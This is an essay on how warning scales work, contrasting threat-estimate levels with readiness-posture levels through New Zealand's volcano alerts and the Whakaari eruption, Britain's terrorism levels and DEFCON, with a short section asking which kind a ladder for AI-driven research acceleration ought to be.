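# Threat levels and readiness levels in warning systems, and which an AI takeoff ladder should use

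## Two things a warning level can say

A warning system alerts people to a danger while they can still act on it. *Early warning system* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements of such a system: knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, communication of warnings by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one element fails, the whole system can fail. For example, an excellent flood forecast is of little use to a town that has no boats.

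In a warning system, specialists interpret observations from instruments and people, an official body announces the result, and everyone else responds. Most of those who respond have neither the time nor the training to check the interpretation, so the announcement commonly gives a level, which is a colour, number or word from a short ordered list.

The evidence behind a warning level rarely comes in steps. Rivers rise by the centimetre, and probabilities move by the percentage point. But responses do come in steps, since a school either opens or doesn't, and a hospital can rehearse plans for only a handful of situations. Levels also make warnings easier to remember and pass on accurately. However, they leave out information. A river just below the line for "orange" and one just above it get different labels even though their water levels are nearly the same, while the mildest and worst cases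 of orange share a label. Somebody also has to choose where the lines go, usually with some response in mind, so a level that looks like a pure measurement can also contain an instruction.

Warning scales can rank different things even when they look similar. The difference also matters for AI, where officials may want a graded scale for signs that progress has begun to accelerate itself.

### Three kinds of scale

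A *threat-estimate level* grades how likely, active or severe a danger is, and that estimate can be wrong. New Zealand's volcano alert levels and Britain's five terrorism threat levels are examples. The British levels give a broad indication of the likelihood of an attack, according to ProtectUK's police guidance page *Threat Levels*.

A *preparedness-posture level* sets how ready people must be. DEFCON, the American military's ladder of alert conditions, is a famous example. In Britain, ProtectUK lists three response levels (normal, heightened and exceptional) alongside the five threat levels, and each response level has its own degree of protective security. Because a posture level is a requirement, it can be unwise or disobeyed, but it cannot be false.

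A *severity scale* grades an event that is under way or over. The best-known one is the *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990 for nuclear accidents. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, and Three Mile Island is rated 5. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's summary of the scale, a rating may be provisional at first and change after further analysis. Such revisions improve a record but would be a serious fault in an alarm, so the IAEA warns against using INES to trigger emergency action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also separates the two uses. According to the NRC's *event scale* page, plants need not use INES to classify events or notify offsite authorities.

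A threat-estimate level may grade either hazard or risk, two words that people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A *hazard* is the dangerous process itself, such as a river in flood. *Risk* also includes who and what the process would harm, and how likely that harm is. A metre of water over an empty meadow is the same hazard as a metre of water over a hospital car park, but the risks are very different.

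### Direction of fit

Philosophers of language call the difference between an estimate and a posture a difference in "direction of fit". The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), and *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975) builds part of a theory on it. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon, bread. A detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the cart. At the door, the two men have identical lists. Suppose, though, that the shopper took pork chops instead of bacon. The detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because his list was right and he took the wrong item.

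Searle calls this a difference in *direction of fit*. Statements and predictions have a word-to-world direction, which means the words are supposed to match how things are. Orders, requests and promises have a world-to-word direction, which means somebody is supposed to make things match the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* says that an assertion succeeds when it is true, and an imperative when someone complies. A threat-estimate level is therefore like the detective's list, and a preparedness-posture level is like the shopper's. A severity scale is also like the detective's list. It differs from a threat estimate mostly in time, much as a report differs from a prediction, but the distinction isn't sharp, since a volcano's alert level may go up because an eruption has already begun.

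When officials set a level, they do more than describe or command, because they also make it the official level. Searle puts acts of this sort in a separate class, *declarations*, in which saying something makes it true. For example, a person becomes chairman when someone with the power to appoint him does so. Likewise, if an agency raises the threat level to "severe", the official level is severe from that moment, even if there is no plot. This raises the question of whether the estimate can still be wrong.

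In Searle's example, when an umpire calls a runner out, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, but whether the fielder really tagged him is still a question of fact. The umpire may have got it wrong, or could even have lied, whereas a head of state who declares war cannot be lying in declaring it. The same contrast applies to warnings. A chief scientist who announces that an eruption is likely, without believing it, has lied. A general who orders heightened readiness without expecting an attack has not lied, though the general may be wasting money or running an exercise.

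Direction of fit classifies what an official literally says, but hearers often infer more. "You're standing on my foot" is a description, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that listeners normally also take it as a demand to move. Many warnings work the same way. An estimate that prompts action is still an estimate, not a posture, just as the remark about the foot is still true or false even if it makes someone step back.

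### Four tests

Officials use "alert", "threat" and "condition" for both kinds of scale, so a scale's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Four questions distinguish them more reliably.

1. What would make the level wrong?
2. Can two bodies facing the same danger properly be at different levels?
3. Does the level change if preparations change and the danger does not?
4. Who has the authority to set it?

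The question about error comes from the supermarket example. A level is an estimate if people should correct a mismatch by changing the level, and a posture if they should correct it by changing what they are doing. The question needs care when the level estimates a probability, because a single outcome can rarely refute such an estimate.

The question about two bodies works because a description's accuracy depends on the facts, which are the same for two bodies facing the same danger. If they publish different estimates, at least one of them is mistaken or lacks evidence that the other has. The right instruction also depends on who must carry it out, because duties, resources and weak points vary. ProtectUK says that Britain's response levels tend to apply to sites. A stadium and a warehouse could therefore, in principle, have different response levels under the same national threat level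 without either being wrong.

To test whether a warning level depends on preparations, one can hold the danger constant and vary the readiness. A readiness level may then change, but an estimate of the hazard should not. Two things can confuse the result. Visible guards may deter an attacker, which changes the danger itself. The scale may also grade risk, in which case better defences should lower the estimate because less harm is expected. For the same reason, two towns facing the same hazard may rightly have different risk levels if their defences differ. Anyone applying these tests must first establish whether the scale grades hazard or risk.

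Authority is the least decisive of the four. Searle points out that a general who asks a private to clean the room has probably given an order, while a private who asks the general has made a request. Because giving orders takes rank and judging takes knowledge, one expects accountable officials to set postures and analysts to set estimates. MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced*, for example, states that the Security Service decides that level independently of ministers, from intelligence on capability, intent and timescale. But an official estimate also needs an appointed estimator. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, a notice from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories, strongly cautions against posting alerts from amateur groups and calls for alerts from bodies that both know the volcano and have responsibility for it.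 A law could also let a minister set an estimate or a scientist close a mountain. Where the answer about authority conflicts with the other three, the other three should prevail.

### What "orange" means in an invented valley

Suppose two towns, Millford and Eastbank, face each other across a river, with banks of the same height. The valley has a flood scale of green, yellow, orange and red, but its handbook doesn't define orange. The hydrologists take it to mean "flooding is likely", which they privately put at about 60 per cent within a day. The flood wardens take it to mean "sandbags out". On Tuesday evening the valley goes to orange, and by Wednesday night the river has not flooded.

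To the hydrologists, orange means a 60 per cent chance of a flood. One dry night can't show whether they were wrong, because two in five such nights should be dry, but a long record can. If only ten floods had followed the last hundred oranges, the hydrologists would have been misdescribing the river, and they ought to change the label or their method, as the detective crosses out "bacon". To the wardens, orange is an order, so no record of floods could show it to be false. The wardens might have disobeyed it by staying in bed. The order might also have been unwise, if the sandbags cost more than they were worth at those odds. That depends on the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

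Suppose the towns differ. Millford has a hospital with its generators in the basement, and its volunteers need twelve hours to lay their sandbags. Eastbank has a steel barrier that one person can close in ten minutes. It makes sense for the wardens to put Millford at orange while Eastbank stays at yellow. The hydrologists would contradict themselves if they did the same, because the river is equally likely to top either bank. They could give Millford the higher level only if the scale graded risk, which would take the hospital's generators into account.

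The next summer Millford buys a steel barrier of its own. The river hasn't changed, so the hydrologists still call orange on the same nights as before, but the wardens can now leave Millford at yellow on many of them. If the mayor finds orange bad for trade, she may have the authority to send the wardens home, but her orders can't change the water level.

So the handbook has one word for two things, and people in the valley could go for years without noticing. A simple signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 helps explain why. One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and acts. Both gain if the act suits the state. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* recounts that the signals that emerge in such models seem to be hybrids of assertion and directive. Once the players have settled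 into a habit, each signal goes with both a state and an act, and nothing in the game favours "a flood is coming" over "lay the sandbags" as its meaning. The same is true of orange as long as people lay sandbags whenever a flood is likely, and only then. The questions about two bodies and about preparations distinguish the two meanings by finding cases where the state and the act do not occur together.

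### AI takeoff

An *AI takeoff* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research enough that progress accelerates itself. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This loop may not keep accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where the gains soon fizzle out. For a takeoff, research labour has to grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Even then, shortages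 of computing power or months-long training runs could hold it back.

The case for a graded scale, or *takeoff ladder*, rests on how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. On central estimates from past data, and if no other bottleneck appeared, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about eighteen months. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence emerges. They also want companies to report indicators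 that an explosion is beginning, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces.

A level that changes "as evidence emerges" should be an estimate, and a level that people "activate" should be a posture. One rung of a takeoff ladder might mean that AI now does half of the research at a leading company, and another might mean that the company must let in outside auditors. The first would be wrong if AI actually did a fifth of the research, while the second could be premature, or the company could ignore it.

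## Levels that estimate the threat

An estimate of AI progress could state that AI already does half of the research at a leading company. It could instead give the chance that AI will do so within a year, or the chance that people will be seriously harmed as a result. All three are threat estimates, but they need different evidence, and one can fall while another rises. New Zealand's volcano scale describes what a volcano is doing now, while Britain's terrorism scale rates how likely an attack is.

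### What New Zealand's volcano levels describe

GNS Science, a government research institute that is now part of Earth Sciences New Zealand, has long given each of New Zealand's active volcanoes a level from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no unrest. Level 1 means minor unrest and level 2 moderate to heightened unrest, which can include earthquakes, gas and bursts of steam. Levels 3, 4 and 5 indicate minor, moderate and major eruptions. GeoNet, the monitoring service that publishes the levels, describes them as the current status of the volcano and warns that "an eruption may occur at any level".

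The top half of this ladder is a severity scale, because it grades an eruption that is under way. Only the three levels in the bottom half apply before an eruption, when people still have time to leave. Whakaari, the country's most active volcano, never goes below level 1, so in practice only two of those levels apply to it.

Each level also has a short note on the most likely hazards. At level 3, for instance, they are near the vent, and at level 5 they extend beyond the volcano. The scale contains no advice about evacuations or closures, because New Zealand leaves those decisions to emergency managers.

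### Five ways to divide the levels

GNS last revised the scale in 2014. From August 2010 to August 2013, a doctoral researcher inside the institute watched scientists decide on levels. The research team also interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the scale in civil defence, aviation, insurance and land management. Tongariro and Whakaari both erupted during those years, so the team could compare what scientists had said in interviews with what they did in a crisis.

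The team found five possible bases for dividing a volcano scale into levels.

| Basis | What a higher level means | A difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed phenomena | The volcano is more active | Users may not know what the activity means for them |
| Magma processes | Magma has probably moved closer to eruption | Scientists often don't know where the magma is |
| Hazard | Dangerous effects are likelier at a given place, or reach further | People may confuse the levels with zones on a hazard map |
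| Risk | Harm to people is likelier or greater | Scientists must also estimate who is exposed |
| A mixture | More activity before an eruption, a wider danger zone during one | The zones, and so the maps, may have to change |

The same eruption can get a different level depending on whether the scale measures risk or observed phenomena. On a risk scale, a modest eruption under Auckland, a city of well over a million people, would rank far above the same eruption on uninhabited Macauley Island, which might never reach the top levels. On a scale of observed phenomena, both eruptions would have the same level.

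Participants liked the risk basis least. This surprised the researchers, who attributed it to the uncertainty of calculating risk and perhaps to unfamiliarity. Scientists clearly preferred observed phenomena, while users slightly preferred the mixture. Only 17 people gave a preference, so this is weak evidence about what users of warnings want in general.

GNS continued to base the levels on observed phenomena and added the notes on hazards. Many participants had also wanted the levels to include a forecast. But a forecast needs a time frame, and it was hard to find wording that would suit every volcano. Some scientists also feared losing credibility if they forecast an eruption that never came. GNS therefore kept forecasts in the written bulletins that accompany the levels. Users could miss them there, because some had told the researchers that they often skipped a bulletin if the level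 hadn't changed. Under the old scale, a volcano could be at level 1 while its bulletin contained a forecast of an imminent eruption.

The revision partly fixed this. The old scale had only one level for unrest at frequently active volcanoes, so scientists who thought a volcano was building towards an eruption had no higher level to use until it erupted. GNS added a second unrest level, now level 2, partly to mark times when an eruption might be more likely.

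The researchers also found that the alert level did not always reflect observed activity alone, although the scale was based on it. GNS scientists vote on the level, and they know roughly how users will respond. When a volcano was near the line between two levels, some hesitated to vote for a rise because it might prove a false alarm and lead users to overreact, so they preferred to wait for a sign of shallow magma. Others would vote for the higher level as a precaution, to get people to respond, so two scientists who agreed about the volcano could vote for different levels.

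### Whakaari, December 2019

Whakaari, or White Island, lies 48 kilometres off the coast of the North Island. Tour companies had been taking visitors into its crater for about thirty years when it erupted at 2:11 pm on 9 December 2019. Hot ash, gas and rock covered the crater floor in less than a minute. In *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, the High Court judge Moore (2025) counts 47 people on the island, 42 tourists and five guides. Twenty-two died, one of them months later, and the other 25 were seriously injured. The dead were 20 tourists and two guides, according to SunLive's *Whakaari eruption coronial inquest to begin*.

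Whakaari was at level 2. GNS had raised it from level 1 on 18 November, saying in a bulletin that the volcano might be entering a period in which eruptions were more likely than normal, and that they could come with little or no warning. So GNS was using level 2 much as the 2014 revision had intended. But the level did not specify a probability of eruption, and its definition did not require the island to be closed.

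Tours continued partly because other people decided whether to run them, and those people heard reassuring statements from GNS. The regional civil defence plan listed tasks for each alert level, but it left an official to judge when the risk had become too great and to advise against landing. Unless that happened, tour operators decided each day whether to go, using GNS's advice on the state of the volcano and their own experience. On the day the level rose, a GNS volcanologist told Radio New Zealand that tour groups could still visit. A GNS volcanologist also told the national duty officer for emergencies that the increase in activity was very small and that there was "no higher risk for people visiting the Island". The duty officer concluded that no action was needed. On 3 December, six days before the eruption, GNS wrote in its bulletin that the current activity posed no direct hazard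 to visitors.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the bulletin of 18 November. If eruptions had become more likely and just as many people were walking around the crater, the risk to visitors had gone up, even if only slightly. The reassurance on 3 December concerned mud that the volcano was already throwing 20 to 30 metres into the air on the far side of the crater lake. It may well have been right about the mud, but a later explosion killed people.

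GNS estimated the risk for its own staff. It drew a ring around the crater lake on its internal maps, and staff needed special approval to go inside. As the estimated risk rose, GNS widened the ring from 220 metres on 30 September to 520 metres by early December. In the same period, the public level rose one step. A volcanologist testified that the maps would have been very useful to the tour operators and the emergency agency, and Moore thought it reasonable to suppose that such information would have influenced decisions about the tours.

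GNS's changes to the alert level after the eruption confused many observers. It raised the level to 4, then lowered it to 3 later the same day. Three days after the eruption, volcanologists put the chance of another eruption in the next 24 hours at 50 to 60 per cent because tremor was increasing. GNS lowered the level to 2 that same day, as The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reported.

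This was correct by the scale's own definitions. The volcano was no longer erupting, so levels 3 to 5 did not apply, and 2 was the highest level left. A scale based on the likelihood of a future eruption would have gone up that day. Level 2 had covered both a November afternoon when a volcanologist thought the increase in activity was very small and a December day when another eruption was more likely than not. Anyone judging the chance of an eruption from the level alone would have treated those two days as equally dangerous.

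According to SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026), scientists lowered Whakaari's alert level from 3 to 2 on 2 November 2026 because they had seen no sign of an eruption for several days, but warned that sudden explosions were still possible. They had no working instruments on the island and relied on distant cameras, satellites and occasional flights. The company that leased the island had withdrawn GNS's permission to land after it faced charges over the 2019 disaster.

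Lack of data can affect the level too. In an earlier bulletin, GeoNet explained that a reduction to level 2 reflected both the current activity and uncertainty about it, since no real-time data were coming from the island. A cautious observatory might keep a quiet volcano at level 2 because its sensors have failed, and someone who sees only the number can't tell this from real unrest.

### Relying on the level

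WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted 13 defendants over the eruption. One was Whakaari Management Ltd, which leased the island and sold access to tour companies. *WorkSafe v Whakaari Management Limited* (District Court of New Zealand, 2023) records that the company's directors admitted it had never obtained a quantitative risk assessment, but said it had taken advice from GNS informally and through the alert bulletins. WorkSafe said the company should have, among other steps, reviewed known hazards whenever the alert level changed or a bulletin came out. On that view, a new level should prompt a company to reassess the risk but cannot replace the assessment.

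The District Court convicted the company in October 2023 and later ordered it to pay about NZ$5.9 million in fines and reparation. In February 2025 the High Court quashed the conviction. Moore held that the company did not manage or control the workplace where the tours took place, so it did not have the duty WorkSafe alleged. Even if it had that duty, it could reasonably have relied on the regional civil defence body and its response plan, and on safety audits of the largest tour operator.

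The ruling was about whether a landlord had to commission its own risk assessment when public bodies had the job of managing the risk, not whether people could rely on the alert level. Moore did not find that level 2 had meant the island was safe to visit, and wrote that the 47 people "should never have been there". The convictions of six other organisations remain, as the regulator noted in *WorkSafe's Statement on High Court decision*. Those organisations include the tour operators, who had pleaded guilty, and GNS itself, which had pleaded guilty to a charge about its own workers.

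At the end of the first phase of the coroner's inquest in November 2025, counsel for bereaved families and survivors asked whether it had ever been appropriate to run tours at level 2 (RNZ, 2025). In September 2026 the inquest heard about Volcanic Air Safaris, one of the two companies with people on the island when it erupted. According to Tourism Ticker, the company had relied too much on GNS's alert levels when deciding to go ahead with tours. "With the benefit of hindsight, we got that wrong," said Tim Barrow, its former director and chief pilot.

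Operators had already had one warning about relying on a low level. Whakaari erupted at level 1 on the night of 27 April 2016, and the blast covered 95 per cent of the tourist trail, but nobody was there. Officials met two days later and concluded that the existing arrangements gave adequate protection. They expressed confidence in what would happen when "significant volcanic activity occurs", although this eruption had come at the lowest level the volcano is ever given.

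### Britain's terrorism levels

None of the five levels on Britain's terrorism threat scale describes what terrorists are doing today. Javid (2019), then Home Secretary, set out their definitions in a statement to Parliament.

| Level | Likelihood of an attack |
|---|---|
| Critical | Highly likely in the near future |
| Severe | Highly likely |
| Substantial | Likely |
| Moderate | Possible, but not likely |
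| Low | Highly unlikely |

From low to severe, each step means a higher likelihood of attack. Severe and critical both mean "highly likely", and differ only in how soon the attack is expected. None of the levels has a percentage attached, and the only time limit in the definitions is "the near future". The government page *Terrorism and national emergencies* says the levels have no expiry date. The scale measures likelihood rather than risk, because the definitions leave out the size of an attack and so treat one man with a knife the same as a bomb on a train.

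The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a body of government intelligence analysts, sets the national level. It weighs the same factors as MI5 did when it set the separate Northern Ireland level, and is just as independent of ministers. ProtectUK now lists JTAC as setting the Northern Ireland level too.

Analysts choose the threat level independently of ministers, but their independence doesn't extend to the design of the scale. Javid, then a minister, announced new definitions for low, substantial and critical while the level stayed at severe. This arrangement protects analysts from a minister who wants a lower level, for example before an election. But new definitions can still change what the public understands by a level when the danger is the same.

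Javid described the levels as a tool for police and security practitioners to decide what protection may be needed. The public should be vigilant at every level. Britain has separate response levels for the protective measures themselves.

Errors are easier to detect on New Zealand's volcano scale than on Britain's terrorism scale. If GNS puts a volcano at level 2 and its instruments show no unrest, the level is wrong, and scientists can correct it that day. If JTAC sets the level at severe, as it did in April 2026 (*UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE*, 2026), a month without an attack is only weak evidence that the level is too high. The analysts may have overestimated the danger, the police may have stopped a plot, or the attack may come later. Even a long record would be hard to interpret, because extra policing at "severe" may prevent some attacks, whereas a volcano's alert level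 has no effect on its activity.

The two kinds of scale also behave differently after a disaster. A volcano level goes up when an eruption begins and comes down when it stops. After a terrorist attack, analysts raise the level on a likelihood scale only if they think the attack makes another more likely or shows that they had underestimated the danger. The end of an attack is not in itself a reason to lower the level.

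For someone deciding whether to visit a crater tomorrow, a good forecast is more useful than a description of today's activity, but scientists may not be able to produce one. A scale of current activity is easier for them to apply, and its errors are easier to find. However, users must then make the forecast themselves, often with much less knowledge than the people who chose the level.

### How often volcano levels gave warning

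Most volcano scales do not explicitly forecast eruptions, but people use them to decide when to evacuate, so it matters whether the alert level rises in time. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions between 1990 and 2013, at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries, including New Zealand. It tracked the level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended, and sorted the results into five patterns.

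| Pattern | What happened to the level | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No rise before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | First rise came after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | Rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | Rose beforehand, but not to the high-alert level | 28 |
| Timely | Rose in steps to a suitably high level beforehand | 10 |

Winson and colleagues counted both "almost" and "timely" as appropriate, a total of 38 eruptions, or about 19 per cent. Only 5 per cent were timely. Among the 40 larger eruptions (at least 3 on the volcanic explosivity index), the appropriate share was about 30 per cent. Larger eruptions tend to have longer and stronger build-ups, while a small steam explosion may give scientists almost no warning signs.

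The analysis also gives a higher figure of 55 per cent, but that is a share of alerts, while the 19 per cent is a share of eruptions. The 55 per cent therefore leaves out the 75 missed eruptions, which had no alert. It also includes about 59 cases in which the level rose and fell without an eruption, all counted as appropriate because the volcano had been restless. That is fair if the level is supposed to describe unrest, but if users took it as a forecast, many of them would call those cases false alarms.

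The 19 per cent figure has the opposite problem, since it is based on whether each scale's level rose before an eruption. A volcano that erupts without showing any unrest counts as "missed" even if its level described it accurately until then. The standard is also lenient in one respect, because it doesn't measure whether anybody was safer as a result. The Whakaari eruption of 2019 came too late for the dataset, but it would count as a success by these rules because GNS had raised the level 21 days earlier and kept it there.

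Better equipment seems to help. Alerts were appropriate in 14 per cent of cases at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and in 43 per cent at those with three or four and better gas or ground-movement monitoring. Winson and colleagues suspected that observatories were too reluctant to raise levels, since 151 alerts were missing or late and only five were premature. They recommended raising levels more freely, even when scientists are still very uncertain. However, the five premature alerts don't include the 59 or so that no eruption followed, so they understate the drawbacks of raising levels more freely.

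A volcano's level also seemed to depend partly on the people living nearby. In one country with many people living near volcanoes, levels were appropriate in 45 per cent of cases where more than a million people lived within 30 kilometres, and in about 21 per cent elsewhere. A second, more sparsely populated country showed a similar pattern, although the worldwide data showed no significant correlation. A case from Indonesia is clearer evidence. When Sinabung sent ash 7 to 10 kilometres into the air in 2013, the national observatory did not raise it to the highest level, because there was little risk to people on the ground. It waited until a lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would be in proportion to the danger.

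## Levels that set readiness

Sinabung's observatory chose a volcano alert level partly by considering the evacuation that would follow. Officials using a preparedness-posture scale are supposed to choose levels this way, by asking what people must be able to do, how quickly, and what it costs to keep them ready. DEFCON is a clear example of such a scale. The emergency classes at American nuclear power plants look similar, but they are harder to classify as threat or readiness levels because operators choose them from instrument readings.

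### DEFCON's origin

Before 1959, each American military command had its own terms for readiness. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, noted in a history from that year that so many directives "could have resulted in great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". Mix-ups had already happened in an air defence exercise called Top Hand, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*. In August 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, approved a common set of "defense readiness conditions", which took effect on 1 November.

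The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the memo in which the Joint Chiefs explained the change. They wanted "a uniform system of progressive readiness" to help them give clear directions to commands that might have to carry out war plans, and to let them work out more quickly how ready each command was. Both reasons concern American forces, and neither involves telling anyone how likely a Soviet attack was.

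| Level | Name in exercises | What the memo asks for |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, which forces can keep up indefinitely while they train and equip |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | A closer intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Some forces go above normal readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum, perhaps with some deployments and civil measures |
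| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness to carry out war plans |

NORAD also answered to Canada, so it could not adopt the new levels without approval. While it sought approval, it used a table to convert between the new levels and its own. NORAD's "normal readiness" covered both DEFCON 5 and DEFCON 4, while DEFCON 3 and DEFCON 2 each covered two of its numbered conditions. A command therefore needs as many levels as it has distinct sets of preparations, which may not be five.

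### What a change sets in motion

The memo's definitions are vague because commanders keep their own plans for each level and carry them out when ordered. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had very detailed plans. *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* describes a checklist that a SAC wing in Kansas used in 1964.

At DEFCON 3, the battle staff at each base assembled and prepared to disperse the aircraft. Planes stayed within four hours of base, and crews worked around the clock to ready any missiles not on alert. At DEFCON 2, everyone came back from leave, most flying stopped so that crews could prepare the bombers, and officers handed out folders with routes and targets. At DEFCON 1, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, started the engines, shut them down again and stayed on board, indefinitely if necessary. Even then, they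 needed one coded message to take off and another to go on to their targets.

In October 1973, SAC went to DEFCON 3 during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Bruce Blair, then a missile officer in Montana, told Smithsonian magazine that he and his partner verified the message in their underground capsule, checked that the blast doors were shut, took the launch keys and authentication codes out of their safes, and laid them on the console. Having them out saved a little time, Blair explained, since an officer might forget the combination to his safe. Between shifts he had to stay at home until the alert ended two days later.

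The same order exhausted Ed MacNeil, a bomber pilot in New Hampshire. Security rules forbade him and his navigator to be alone with their target folders, so until guards took charge of the aircraft, neither could sleep or go to the bathroom without the other. By his account, they had slept less than two hours in 36, the weather was bad, and the aircraft was heavier than any he had flown. The order was meant to raise readiness, but it had left this crew less fit to fly. It changed little for the American fleet in the Mediterranean, which was already busy shadowing Soviet warships.

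### Forces at different levels

DEFCON levels set military readiness, though popular accounts often describe them as a threat scale. The Aviationist calls DEFCON "a ranking of perceived nuclear threat level", but all five definitions it quotes from the memo describe a "readiness posture", and none gives a likelihood of war. Readiness and threat are easy to confuse because officials usually raise readiness when they think the danger has grown. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes the levels as graduated to match situations of varying military severity.

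But forces that faced the same enemy have often been at different levels. SAC stayed at DEFCON 4 for many years, even when there was no crisis. Smithsonian magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response* recounts that on 22 October 1962, after the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs ordered American forces worldwide to go to DEFCON 3. SAC soon went further, to DEFCON 2. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the other commands went to DEFCON 3, except the US Air Forces in Europe.

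These levels make sense as orders. SAC's bombers had to get off the ground before Soviet missiles could hit them, which left perhaps 15 minutes, and few other forces had to react so fast. As threat estimates, the levels would have implied that war was more likely for a bomber crew in Nebraska than for an airman in Germany, who was much closer to Soviet troops. William Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that by 24 October SAC had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment. SAC remained on high alert until 24 November, almost four weeks after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

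The end of the 1973 alert is weaker evidence. SAC returned to normal on 26 October, most of the European command on 31 October, and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean only on 17 November. The fleet was facing Soviet ships at close range, so a local threat estimate might also have come down later for the fleet than for SAC.

The alert of 11 September 2001 shows the difference between the two kinds of scale more clearly. After the attacks, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, ordered DEFCON 3. According to Blair, officials knew that DEFCON, built for war between states, suited them badly, but using it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of American bases. They chose the level for that one measure, but it also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert and closed the blast doors at NORAD's command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain. Anyone who read DEFCON 3 as a threat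 estimate would have concluded that nuclear war was closer. A scale need not bundle its measures so tightly. Under France's Vigipirate security plan, for instance, officials can add individual measures.

The American system does have a separate term for a threat estimate, so people do not have to infer it from the readiness level. Above the five DEFCONs are two emergency conditions. One of them, "air defense emergency", indicates that an attack on North America is probable, imminent or already taking place. That declaration would be false if nobody was attacking or about to attack. If either emergency condition is in force, the rest of the armed forces go to DEFCON 1.

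### Alerts as signals

The Pentagon keeps the current DEFCON secret, but a rival who sees bombers preparing for take-off will draw conclusions about American intentions. SAC's planners counted on this for crises that escalated slowly, when bombers were to fly to set points and circle there so that the sight of them might convince Soviet leaders of American resolve.

In October 1962 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also broadcast an alert message over unscrambled radio, according to *Volume 5, No. 1753* (2015) on the history blog JFK+50. The Soviet Union raised its alert levels too, though not as high. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) argues that the danger of accidents and miscalculation pushed both leaders towards a settlement, and that SAC's alert came to symbolise that danger. It is hard to say how much the alert itself contributed, because Khrushchev also faced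 a naval blockade and a possible invasion of Cuba.

The 1973 alert is easier to judge, because historians know what both sides were thinking. On the evening of 24 October, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote that he might have to act alone if the United States would not help enforce a ceasefire between Egypt and Israel. Henry Kissinger, Secretary of State and national security adviser, took this as a threat to send troops. He met Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and a few other officials at the White House while President Nixon was asleep. At 11:41 pm the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3.

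Schlesinger recalled that the alert "was our way of conveying the message" that "We are quite capable of reacting; don't you dare do anything." The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of the Pentagon's official history, shows how hard it was to send that message only to Moscow. Kissinger wanted to keep the alert quiet at home, but reservists' families were getting phone calls telling the reservists to report to base, and he heard the news on the radio the next morning. America's NATO allies, apart from Britain, were furious that nobody had consulted them. Reporters asked whether the alert was meant to distract from Watergate.

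The officials had also worried that the Soviets might not notice the alert in time, so they moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division. The Soviets detected the alert immediately, but did not understand it as the officials had intended. Brezhnev had been bluffing and had no serious plans to intervene. He wondered whether troubles at home had strained Nixon's nerves. Some of his colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces in response, but he refused: "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

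So the alert probably did not prevent an invasion, since none was coming, and it might have led to a Soviet mobilisation if Brezhnev had listened to his colleagues. Kissinger thought it had worked. Raising readiness was defensible given what he knew at the time, because a precaution can be reasonable even when it rests on a false estimate of Soviet intentions. But because the estimate was false, the quiet afterwards is little evidence of whether the signal had any effect.

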